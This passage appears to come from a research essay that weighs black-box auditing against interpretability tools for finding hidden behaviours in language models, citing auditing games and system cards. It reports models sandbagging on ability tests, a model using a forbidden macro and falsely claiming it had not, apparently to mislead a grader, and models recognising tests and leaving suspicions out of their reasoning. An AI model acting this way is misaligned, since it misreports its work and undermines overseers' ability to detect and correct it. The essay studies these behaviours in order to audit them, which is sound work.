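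The best black-box score should also be interpreted carefully, because text completion worked especially well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, presumably by leading them to write similar documents. The tool may therefore mostly recover training text, which is the same worry that Bricken and others' result raised about SAEs. A real model's unwanted behaviour might not come from such documents, and almost nothing worked on models trained with chats and KTO. Still, based on these results, an auditor would start with black-box tools and add activation oracles before SAEs.

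Black-box methods have not been enough in every auditing game. Taylor and others found that black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of ability. That result alone doesn't show that access to the models' internals would have been enough.

### Problems found in released models

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning tends to leave clear traces in a small part of the network. Interpretability would therefore have stronger evidence in its favour if it were the first method to expose a problem in a model being prepared for release. AI companies report investigations of such models in system cards, the documents that accompany their release.

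Most of the cases that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe from Anthropic's audits don't meet this standard, because people or automated tests had noticed the behaviour first. Anyone could see that Opus 4.6 was replying in Russian, and the interpretability tool helped to explain why. Automated behavioural tests revealed that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output. In one case, a calculator rigged to be wrong returned 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The interpretability tool's descriptions helped to explain this too, by suggesting that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. A separate method of tracing the computation supported this explanation.

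A stronger candidate comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying that it hadn't. Descriptions of its activations referred to a grader that this line might mislead, but its written output never mentioned a grader. A careful reader of the output could have caught the macro and the false statement, but not the reasoning about a grader. So interpretability seems to have exposed a motive, though not the misbehaviour.

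The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 made a similar contribution. Researchers already knew that the model recognised tests, and they used steering to learn how much this mattered. Such results help a company decide whether to release a model, but the original hope was that a scan of the internals would reveal a danger nobody had reason to suspect.

### Problems that every method misses

Overlap between two lists can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. In the illustrative contest, A found 18 of B's 25 confirmed concepts, or 72%. If A finds 72% of everything, its 20 concepts imply a total of

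$$\frac{20 \times 25}{18} \approx 28,$$

and since the two methods found 27 between them, only about one concept remains. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in this way. But the calculation assumes that a concept B finds is no easier for A than any other. Two discovery methods usually find the same easy concepts and miss the same hard ones, so the true total could be far higher. If both rely on a language model to put the concept into words, for example, both may miss whatever that model can't describe.

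Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by planting the behaviours to be found, because they then know which ones the investigators missed. But they can plant only behaviours they have thought of, so a contest that ranks tools on 14 planted behaviours can't measure how many natural problems every tool would miss.

If future models write down less of their reasoning, or learn to keep it uninformative, black-box methods could lose their advantage even if SAEs don't improve. Opus 4.6's unspoken suspicions suggest that written reasoning already leaves some things out. Interpretability would not necessarily become the better approach, though, since in AuditBench the stricter training against confessions also made the internal tools less useful.
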